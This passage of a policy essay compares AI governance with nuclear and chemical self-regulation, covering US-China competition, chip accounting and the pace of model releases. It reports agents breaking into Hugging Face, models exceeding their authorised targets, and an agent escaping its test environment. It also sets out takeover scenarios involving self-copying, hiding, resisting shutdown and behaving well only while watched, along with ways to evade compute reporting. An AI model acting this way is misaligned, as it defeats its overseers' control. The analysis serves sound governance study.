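Thomas doubts that insurance is enough without government regulation. Private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, while airlines insure a single aircraft for between $750 million and $2 billion. Insurers against hacking took decades to make their customers safer, and succeeded mostly by insisting on basic measures such as prompt software updates. An AI insurer could probably enforce similar measures, such as tighter control over access to a model's weights. Setting a fair premium for a model that might help someone make a pathogen would be much harder, because the insurer would have neither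 a long record of losses nor a conclusive test of how dangerous the model is.

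## Competition between countries

An American insurer or industry regulator could not inspect a developer in Hangzhou, where the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Members of the nuclear and chemical schemes rarely faced the threat of being undercut by foreign companies, so the schemes' record is weak evidence about how well self-regulation works under foreign competition.

### Why the older industries could mostly ignore foreign rivals

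The United States generates the electricity it uses, apart from some trade with Canada and Mexico. If INPO persuaded a utility in Ohio to shut down a reactor for repairs, a laxer operator in the Soviet Union could not take the utility's customers.

Like nuclear plants, chemical plants cannot move and must obey local law. But their products travel by ship, so a manufacturer in a country with weak rules can undercut an American one, and a multinational can choose where to build its next plant. How much this matters depends on how much the safety precautions cost. Suppose shipping a chemical to the United States adds 5% to its price. A foreign producer that skips a precaution worth 1% of the price is still more expensive, while one that skips precautions worth 8% can undercut American producers by 3%. Under Responsible Care, companies were mainly expected to improve their management, which is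 fairly cheap, and chemical associations in dozens of other countries adopted the programme.

### Chernobyl and the World Association of Nuclear Operators

Foreign operators could still hurt the American nuclear industry by having an accident. After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, although none was of the Chernobyl type. Germany ordered its oldest reactors to shut down within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan.

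Operators from both sides of the Cold War therefore founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its peer reviews resemble INPO's, and nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear power station is a member.

WANO is weaker than INPO because no regulator has power over all its members. The International Atomic Energy Agency can advise a country on reactor safety but cannot close a plant. WANO also keeps its reviews confidential, so the public cannot press a badly run plant to improve. Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, was a WANO member in 2011, when the plant was hit by a tsunami much larger than the company had prepared for. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and extended them to emergency planning.

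WANO shows that companies from hostile countries can cooperate on safety. Cooperation was easier because the companies were not competing for customers, and because a visitor who watches a crew maintain a pump learns nothing about building weapons. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that more complex technologies require closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

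AI testing is a hard case by that standard. A Chinese reviewer who saw how Anthropic tests a model for hacking would learn how good the model was, and perhaps something about hacking. American companies also find mutual testing difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models.

### Models that cross borders as files

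AI developers can damage one another's reputations across borders, as nuclear operators can, but they also compete for the same customers. A company in Brazil can switch from an American model to a Chinese one by changing a few lines of code. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Beijing is using open-source AI to court the rest of the world. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading American models.

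Competition between countries limits what one careful company can achieve. If an American developer withholds a model because it is too good at hacking, and an equally capable open-weight model appears elsewhere, the developer has only delayed public access to that capability, perhaps by eight months. The delay helps if hospitals and banks use it to fix their software. After the open-weight model is released, nobody can recall or repair the copies, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

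Open-weight models are also the easiest to examine. An American government laboratory can download a Chinese model and test it for as long as it likes without asking permission. These tests have the usual limits of capability tests, and they cover only what the developer has chosen to release, which may be much less capable than its best model.

### How uncertainty encourages haste

Suppose an American developer wants to spend four extra months making a model safer. If its nearest Chinese rival is eight months behind, the delay costs little. If the rival is two months behind, the developer loses its lead. Let B be the value it places on the safety work, C the loss it expects from being overtaken, and p its estimate of the chance that the rival is close enough to overtake it. The delay is worthwhile if:

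B > p × C

If B is 30 and C is 100, the developer should delay only when p is below 30%. Suppose the rival is eight months behind, but the developer cannot tell and puts p at 50%. It skips the safety work even though it could have done the work and kept its lead. The Chinese developer may be making the same calculation about an American model it has not seen.

Governments may value C very highly. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories must stay ahead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

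The Manhattan Project is an example of this kind of haste. It began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the finding came too late to slow the project.

Uncertainty can also make a developer more patient. A developer that wrongly thinks its rival is far behind will take the four months, but would hurry if it learned the truth. Hatz cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. So knowing exactly how capable a rival is does not always help. Knowing that the rival had also paused would help more, because each side could then wait without falling behind.

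### Counting chips instead of capabilities

The best response to these difficulties is to monitor the physical inputs to training instead. Haydn Belfield argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the advanced chips used to train frontier models are detectable, countable and made by very few companies. They make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so governments could track them and ignore the chips in phones and cars.

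Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, since each depends on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could control. The chip supply is more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls sensitive equipment, and each item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea.

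Under Belfield's plan, an international agency would set safety standards and check that countries met them. Members would sell advanced chips only to countries that complied. A country could not easily avoid this by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years. A registry would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it.

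Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If an operator has secretly removed 1% of the chips from a data centre, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question over the network and timing the answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can be no more than 600 kilometres away, provided nobody has copied its secret key.

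### Ways around a chip count

Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. Both are happening to some extent.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it will take 12,500 in three years and about 390 in eight. Some of the technology that inspectors would need could realistically take eight years to arrive. Ansari rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and finds that those a treaty would need most, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did, are among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that metering and similar technology would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another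 four years to become widespread.

A chip count would still help spot whoever reaches a new capability first, because the first attempt usually takes the most computing power. Governments could use the warning to prepare before versions that need less computing power appeared.

Developers might also hide a large training run by dividing it up. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, an open model, into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. By sending the jobs to different cloud companies, it could have stayed below a reporting limit that applied to each company separately. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents. These models are small by current standards, and nobody has shown that this method can train frontier models.

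A very large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But its power use does not show whether it is training AI or modelling the climate. Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who are trying to fool it.

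Computing power is also only loosely related to danger. Retraining a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the computing power originally used to train it. A developer could train a model above a legal limit, keep it private and use it to train a smaller model below the limit. Developers with equally large data centres may differ greatly in how carefully they work.

### Comparison with nuclear material accounting

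The International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience of checking an input to find out whether a country is making something dangerous. Its method is partly bookkeeping. A plant records its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records and calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 180 and ends with 512, then 8 kilograms are missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

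Nuclear bookkeeping is imperfect too. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras. Chips are easier to count because they have serial numbers, but the count is harder to interpret:

| | Plutonium | AI chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How inspectors count it | Weigh and sample it | Read serial numbers | They cannot count the copies |
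| Amount that matters | About 8 kg | Changes as algorithms improve | One copy |
| What happens to the books after a theft | They show a shortage | They show a shortage | They still balance |

Accounting for chips can help a government notice a large training run. But a thief can copy the finished model and leave the original in place, so keeping the model from spreading depends on the developer's security.

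Bookkeeping also covers only what a country declares. In the 1980s the agency's inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

Chips that China makes for itself could leave a similar gap. In November 2026 Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip, was the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Few Chinese orders had arrived because China was trying to build its own supply, though Bessent thought China was many years behind. The Commerce Department had just tightened its restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. These controls probably slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage China to make chips that never appear in American sales records.

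Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. Belfield thinks an international agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, which would do little about the rivalry that worries American developers most. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

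### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think the talks can give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. By late September, the two governments had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

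President Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the term "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

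Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remain unresolved. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

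Some of these promises would be much easier to check than others:

| Promise | Has either side made it? | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| To report an AI incident that crosses the border | They have agreed on a channel, but not publicly on what to report | Whether the report matches the victim's records |
| To report a near miss inside a laboratory | No | Almost nothing without a whistleblower or a spy |
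| To keep humans in major military decisions | Yes, according to Bessent | Almost nothing |
| To limit the size of training runs | No | Power use and construction at large sites, but not what the chips are doing |

The incident channel could be valuable even though the two governments distrust each other, because the victim of an attack may not know whose AI agent is responsible, as happened with Hugging Face. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital during a test, a quick message from Beijing might stop Washington from treating the break-in as an act of war. A government behind a deliberate attack could send the same message, so Washington would want technical records to compare with the hospital's own.

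The military promise is much harder to verify. A missile strike looks the same from outside whether an officer considered it carefully or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect its command systems.

A limit on training runs would be the most useful promise for a developer deciding whether to spend four more months on safety. If American inspectors could confirm that Chinese developers were keeping to the limit, the developer could lower its estimate of p. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered such a limit.

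## Fast change and failures that cannot be undone

Any agreed limit on training runs would go out of date as algorithms improved, so somebody would have to keep revising it. The chemical and nuclear industries revised their rules as they learned from accidents, often over many years. AI models change within months, and some of the accidents people fear from them might leave nobody able to learn from what happened.

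### How long the older industries took to learn

The chemical and nuclear industries went through much the same cycle. After an accident, investigators worked out the cause, and companies or regulators wrote new rules. Inspectors checked whether plants followed the rules, and eventually somebody measured whether the plants had become safer.

The nuclear industry formed INPO within nine months of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO began inspecting plants well before it had finished writing its inspection criteria. In a letter to the NRC's safety advisers in July 1980, it reported that it had made three pilot visits to utilities and then carried out its first official evaluations in May and June. It had enough staff for two inspection teams and wanted eight. It had identified 80 areas of plant operation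 that needed written criteria, but had drafted preliminary criteria for only 39.

INPO could analyse a single incident even faster. On 26 February 1980 the Crystal River plant in Florida lost power to some of its instruments. INPO and another industry body wrote a report on the incident in March, and the plant's owner passed it to the NRC and the rest of the industry.

Measurable improvement took several years. INPO's president, Pate, reported in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* that significant events per reactor fell from 1.64 in 1981 to 0.53 in 1985. But the share of maximum output that reactors could produce rose only from 59.9% in 1980 to 60.7% in 1985, and the large gains came later. Someone judging INPO in 1985 could have called it a success or a disappointment, depending on the measure.

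The law changed much more slowly. The NRC's *Training and Qualification* explains that in January 1983 Congress gave the agency a year to issue regulations or guidance on training plant staff. A new board accredited the industry's first training programmes that August. INPO's president then urged the NRC to wait, warning that a rule would "end the march to excellence". The NRC issued only a policy statement endorsing INPO's scheme. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a court ruled that Congress had required binding instructions. The NRC issued them in April 1993, 14 years after the accident, and wrote them so that INPO's existing programmes would not have to change.

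Self-regulation covered training nearly ten years before the law did, but the industry also used its early action to argue for delaying the law.

The chemical industry took longer at every stage. Phillips, who managed Responsible Care for the American association, dates its adoption to 31 October 1988 rather than 1989, but either way it began about four or five years after Bhopal. Li and colleagues date compulsory outside certification to 2005, but Phillips says the association's board approved it in 2002 and companies phased it in. The association expected about 300 facilities to have certificates by the end of 2007. So 2005 is a reasonable middle date, but many plants changed later, which would have made any effect on accidents harder to detect.

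Members' reluctance caused some of this delay. Phillips describes a heated debate in which they worried about the cost during an economic downturn and about facing yet another audit. Meanwhile, as the law came to require more of what the programme covered, the share of Responsible Care that went beyond regulations fell from 87% in 1988 to 25% by 2002.

Even a good inspection does not guarantee a quick correction. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, INPO concluded in December 1985 that the performance of the company running Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania was still declining. The NRC did not order the plant to shut down until 31 March 1987. Problems that affected many plants could take longer. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC took between several months and more than ten years to resolve them.

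### How many AI models pass in that time

On 18 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. This pace overstated progress, because Neon scored only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon on a combined index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Releases can also be uneven. In September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that the company's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had still not appeared, although Google had promised it for June.

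Scores on a fixed test are a better guide. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model interactive puzzles without stating the rules or the goal (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that frontier models scored under 1%. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz.

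The September and November scores come from ARC Prize's standard test setup. OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. A regulator's judgment in March that models could not cope with unfamiliar situations would have been badly out of date by September, although solving puzzles is not in itself a dangerous capability.

If a correction takes L years and a new generation of models appears every g years, L ÷ g generations pass before the correction arrives. With a five-year correction and six-month generations, that is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10. Applying the same assumption about AI to the older industries' corrections gives:

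| Correction | Time it took | Six-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| INPO's report on the Crystal River incident | About a month | Less than 1 |
| INPO's first official evaluation after Three Mile Island | 14 months | About 2 |
| Binding rule on nuclear training | 14 years | 28 |
| Compulsory certification after Bhopal | About 20 years | 40 |

Some rules, such as requirements to guard model weights or report an escaped agent, would be as useful for the tenth generation of models as for the first. Tests and thresholds become outdated much faster. Thomas argues that a framework designed for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4.

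Fast change also shortens each model's safety record. A reactor can run for decades with much the same design. If a developer replaces an AI model after six months, there are only six months of experience with it, and its successor may behave differently.

### Fixing software faster

AI developers can also correct their mistakes much faster than a chemical company can rebuild a plant. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once.

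After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra was ready by early September, so OpenAI had a test and a better result within about two months of the incident, whereas the nuclear industry took nine months just to set up INPO.

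But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks later, partly because it exceeded its instructions. The company had a way to detect a particular kind of overreach, and one model had passed, but the next model still overstepped its limits. OpenAI deserves credit for catching the problem before release.

Developers can also run far more trials than nuclear operators. A fleet of 100 reactors would take 30 years to accumulate 3,000 reactor-years, while a developer could put a model through 3,000 simulated tasks in a day. If 3,000 independent runs showed no misconduct, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 1 in 1,000, provided that real tasks resembled the simulated ones. But if customers ran a million tasks a day, a rate just below that limit would still mean almost 1,000 incidents a day.

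Rules can change quickly too. Thomas's proposed industry regulator could update its tests immediately and get larger changes approved within months. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) similarly argues that oversight must work at "software speed". Faster updates would address much of the worry about slow rules, but they would help less with the last stage of the cycle. Even if a developer can rerun a test overnight, it may take years of real use to learn whether the test predicts serious harm.

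### What "irreversible" means

Speed matters less if every mistake leaves time to correct it. Bhopal killed thousands of people, which no reform could undo, but governments and companies were still able to respond. Three Mile Island did far less harm. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* says its small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects, yet the accident brought sweeping changes to training, emergency planning and regulation.

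People who worry about irreversible AI failures usually mean failures that leave society unable to correct its mistakes, which is worse than a harm that nobody can undo. Makrehchi uses the phrase "one-way doors" for AI risks such as runaway automation and the use of models to develop biological weapons.

In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and people can no longer stop or change it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, treat such a takeover as AI's counterpart to a reactor meltdown. They also warn that a system that a company uses only internally might establish itself outside the company's computers without regulators seeing it. Unlike a melted reactor core, a capable AI system might hinder the people trying to contain it by copying itself, hiding or interfering with attempts to shut it down. If it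 succeeded permanently, people would have no chance to apply what they had learned.

Once an engineered pathogen is spreading, withdrawing the AI model that helped someone make it does not stop the outbreak, but vaccines and quarantines might. Institutions might also recover, even after enormous loss of life. Makrehchi notes that the Black Death caused labour shortages and social upheaval but did not permanently alter systems of government. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a designed pathogen could be worse than a natural one.

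Nobody can recall published model weights, so a release is irreversible immediately, though the harm might come much later or never. Releasing weights is most dangerous when nobody yet knows what the model can do. If a developer discovers that its model can help novices make a pathogen, it can switch the model off if the model runs only on its own servers, but once the weights are public, it can only warn people and help them prepare.

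### A small yearly risk

Suppose the chance of a final failure is 1% a year. The chance of at least one over 20 years is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The 1% is only an illustration, and the real chance would change as models and safeguards changed. But the calculation shows how a risk that seems tolerable in any one year can add up over time.

A clean record would be weak evidence that the risk was lower. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of going 20 years without a failure is 82%. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% were equally likely should still give the higher figure a probability of about 45% after 20 years without a failure. If a failure would kill everyone, any record that people could consult would contain no such failures.

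Punishing a developer after the event would also stop working if the failure had destroyed the courts, because the penalty S in the earlier deterrence formula would then be zero. Thomas argues that safeguards therefore have to come before release, as tests and mechanisms that can halt a dangerous model.

### Demanding proof first

If society cannot learn from a final failure, developers seem to need a safety case, though not a mathematical proof, before they build or release a system that could cause one. Most present arrangements let a developer go ahead unless someone finds a problem. If the developer had to make a safety case first, an ambiguous test result would be a reason to wait.

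The standard would have to be high. Keeping the risk over 20 years below 1% requires a yearly risk of about 0.05% or less. By the rule of three, showing this from a clean record would take about 6,000 years. The developer would instead have to argue from how the system works, for example by showing that the model lacks some necessary ability or that independent safeguards would stop it.

Reactor engineers can make this sort of argument because they understand what happens to an overheating core. Kierans and colleagues think that new catalogues of AI risks make it easier than ever to adapt safety cases to AI, though they acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear. A catalogue helps a developer remember each danger but doesn't include its probability. Reviewers who disagree about the probabilities will disagree about whether the safety case succeeds.

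Safety documents can also hide problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" beneath formal compliance. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could likewise write a long safety case that left out the most awkward possibility. Someone outside the company would need the expertise to notice the omission and the authority to block the release.

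The argument for requiring proof of safety first is strongest when an action cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights. It is weaker for a chatbot that a developer can withdraw within minutes, because demanding near-certainty could delay useful systems for little gain in safety.

### Expecting gradual harms and recovery

Many researchers think planning around a single final failure is a mistake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories invent it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. On their view, an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it control of something critical, so failures would usually show up while the stakes were low.

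Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Better software security, for instance, protects a hospital from any attacker, including one using a model that nobody had tested. This is useful when dangers are hard to see, because the hospital can repair its software without knowing which model is dangerous.

Makrehchi finds some support for this outlook in history. The paper lists seven great disruptions, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that societies eventually absorbed each one into new institutions. It includes nuclear weapons because ordinary life continued under deterrence and treaties, even though the weapons could destroy civilisation.

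Even if the seven cases were comparable and independent, they would be too few to rule out a chance of final failure as high as 35% per disruption, using the same 95% standard as the rule of three. The list also counts the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492 as absorbed, although the Aztec and Inca states did not recover from it. Makrehchi accepts that AI could have manageable typical effects and still carry extreme risks.

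The attack on Hugging Face partly supports each side. Nobody died, the companies investigated, and OpenAI developed a new test, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a warning event to work. But slow adoption did not protect against the attack, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that nobody had put in charge of anything important.

Makrehchi proposes a way to tell which outlook the evidence supports. If audits, adversarial testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm, ordinary governance is working, whereas harm that grows faster than oversight suggests a more dangerous break with the past. This test is sensible for frequent harms, but it could mislead about a rare catastrophe, just as falling injury rates misled BP before the Texas City explosion.

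The gradual view seems right about most AI harms, and resilience is worth having in either case. But the gradual view relies too heavily on warnings if it assumes the worst failure must come after smaller ones that people notice and understand.

### Acting before a disaster

People have sometimes restrained a technology without waiting for an accident. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* surveys past cases resembling AI and examines six in more detail. The two most successful were the physicist Leo Szilard's 1939–1940 campaign to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms.

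In both cases, events had made the danger seem plausible. Szilard's campaign gained support as the war and the threat of a German bomb became more serious. The Asilomar conference followed experimental results that suggested a possible hazard. An effort to govern nanotechnology lacked such a visible threat and failed. Loke therefore suggests identifying AI "fire alarms" (events that would persuade people to act) in advance and preparing to use them.

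Loke rated the original cases after an hour or two of research on each and calls the ratings highly subjective. Six cases also cannot show that visible danger caused the successes, because both communities were small and had support from respected scientists and journals. Still, the examples show that a warning can be a war or a laboratory result rather than a disaster.

Choosing the alarms beforehand would also keep a developer from having to decide how much an incident matters as a launch date approaches. If the developer has already promised to stop when a certain thing happens, outsiders can at least tell whether it kept the promise, provided they hear about the incident.

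### Near misses without an agreed path to disaster

To score a nuclear precursor, analysts must agree on what else would have had to go wrong to cause a meltdown, and no such agreement exists for a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

Suppose two experts assess an AI agent that has escaped its test environment. They agree on four further steps to a catastrophe but not on how likely each one is. The figures are invented:

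| Further step | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff fail to notice in time | 10% | 50% |
| The agent obtains lasting access to computers | 10% | 50% |
| It tries to keep control from people | 1% | 10% |
| Later attempts to stop it fail | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe after the escape | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 80 |

Each percentage is the chance of that step if the earlier ones have happened. The experts watched the same event, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 1,250. Expert B would want to stop all similar testing immediately, while Expert A might be content with a software fix. A third expert might reject the list of steps altogether.

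The law would face the same difficulty. Thomas discusses proposals to make developers pay punitive damages for near misses and points out that either legislators or courts would have to define a near miss. Legislation is hard to change, and courts build precedent slowly, so the definition might suit an earlier generation of models.

Near misses are still useful for finding and fixing weak safeguards. An agent that gets onto the internet without permission has defeated a particular safeguard, whether or not it would have gone on to cause harm. Engineers can find out how it got through, repair the gap and check whether other developers have the same one. They can also count escapes per thousand test runs. INPO similarly set up a programme to review the nuclear industry's incidents in 1980, when half of its inspection criteria were still unwritten.

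Such counts can mislead in two ways. Some failures may give no warning, because a developer can deliberately publish a dangerous model's weights without having had a near miss first. A capable model with hidden aims might also behave well until it had a good chance of success, whereas a faulty valve behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Fewer observed escapes could therefore mean either that models are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection.

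A developer can allow for this by treating every serious breach as a reason to stop, without first estimating how close it came to disaster. The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue in June had to judge whether an alert was serious enough to end it. They would not have had to make that judgement under a rule that any unauthorised internet access ends the test.
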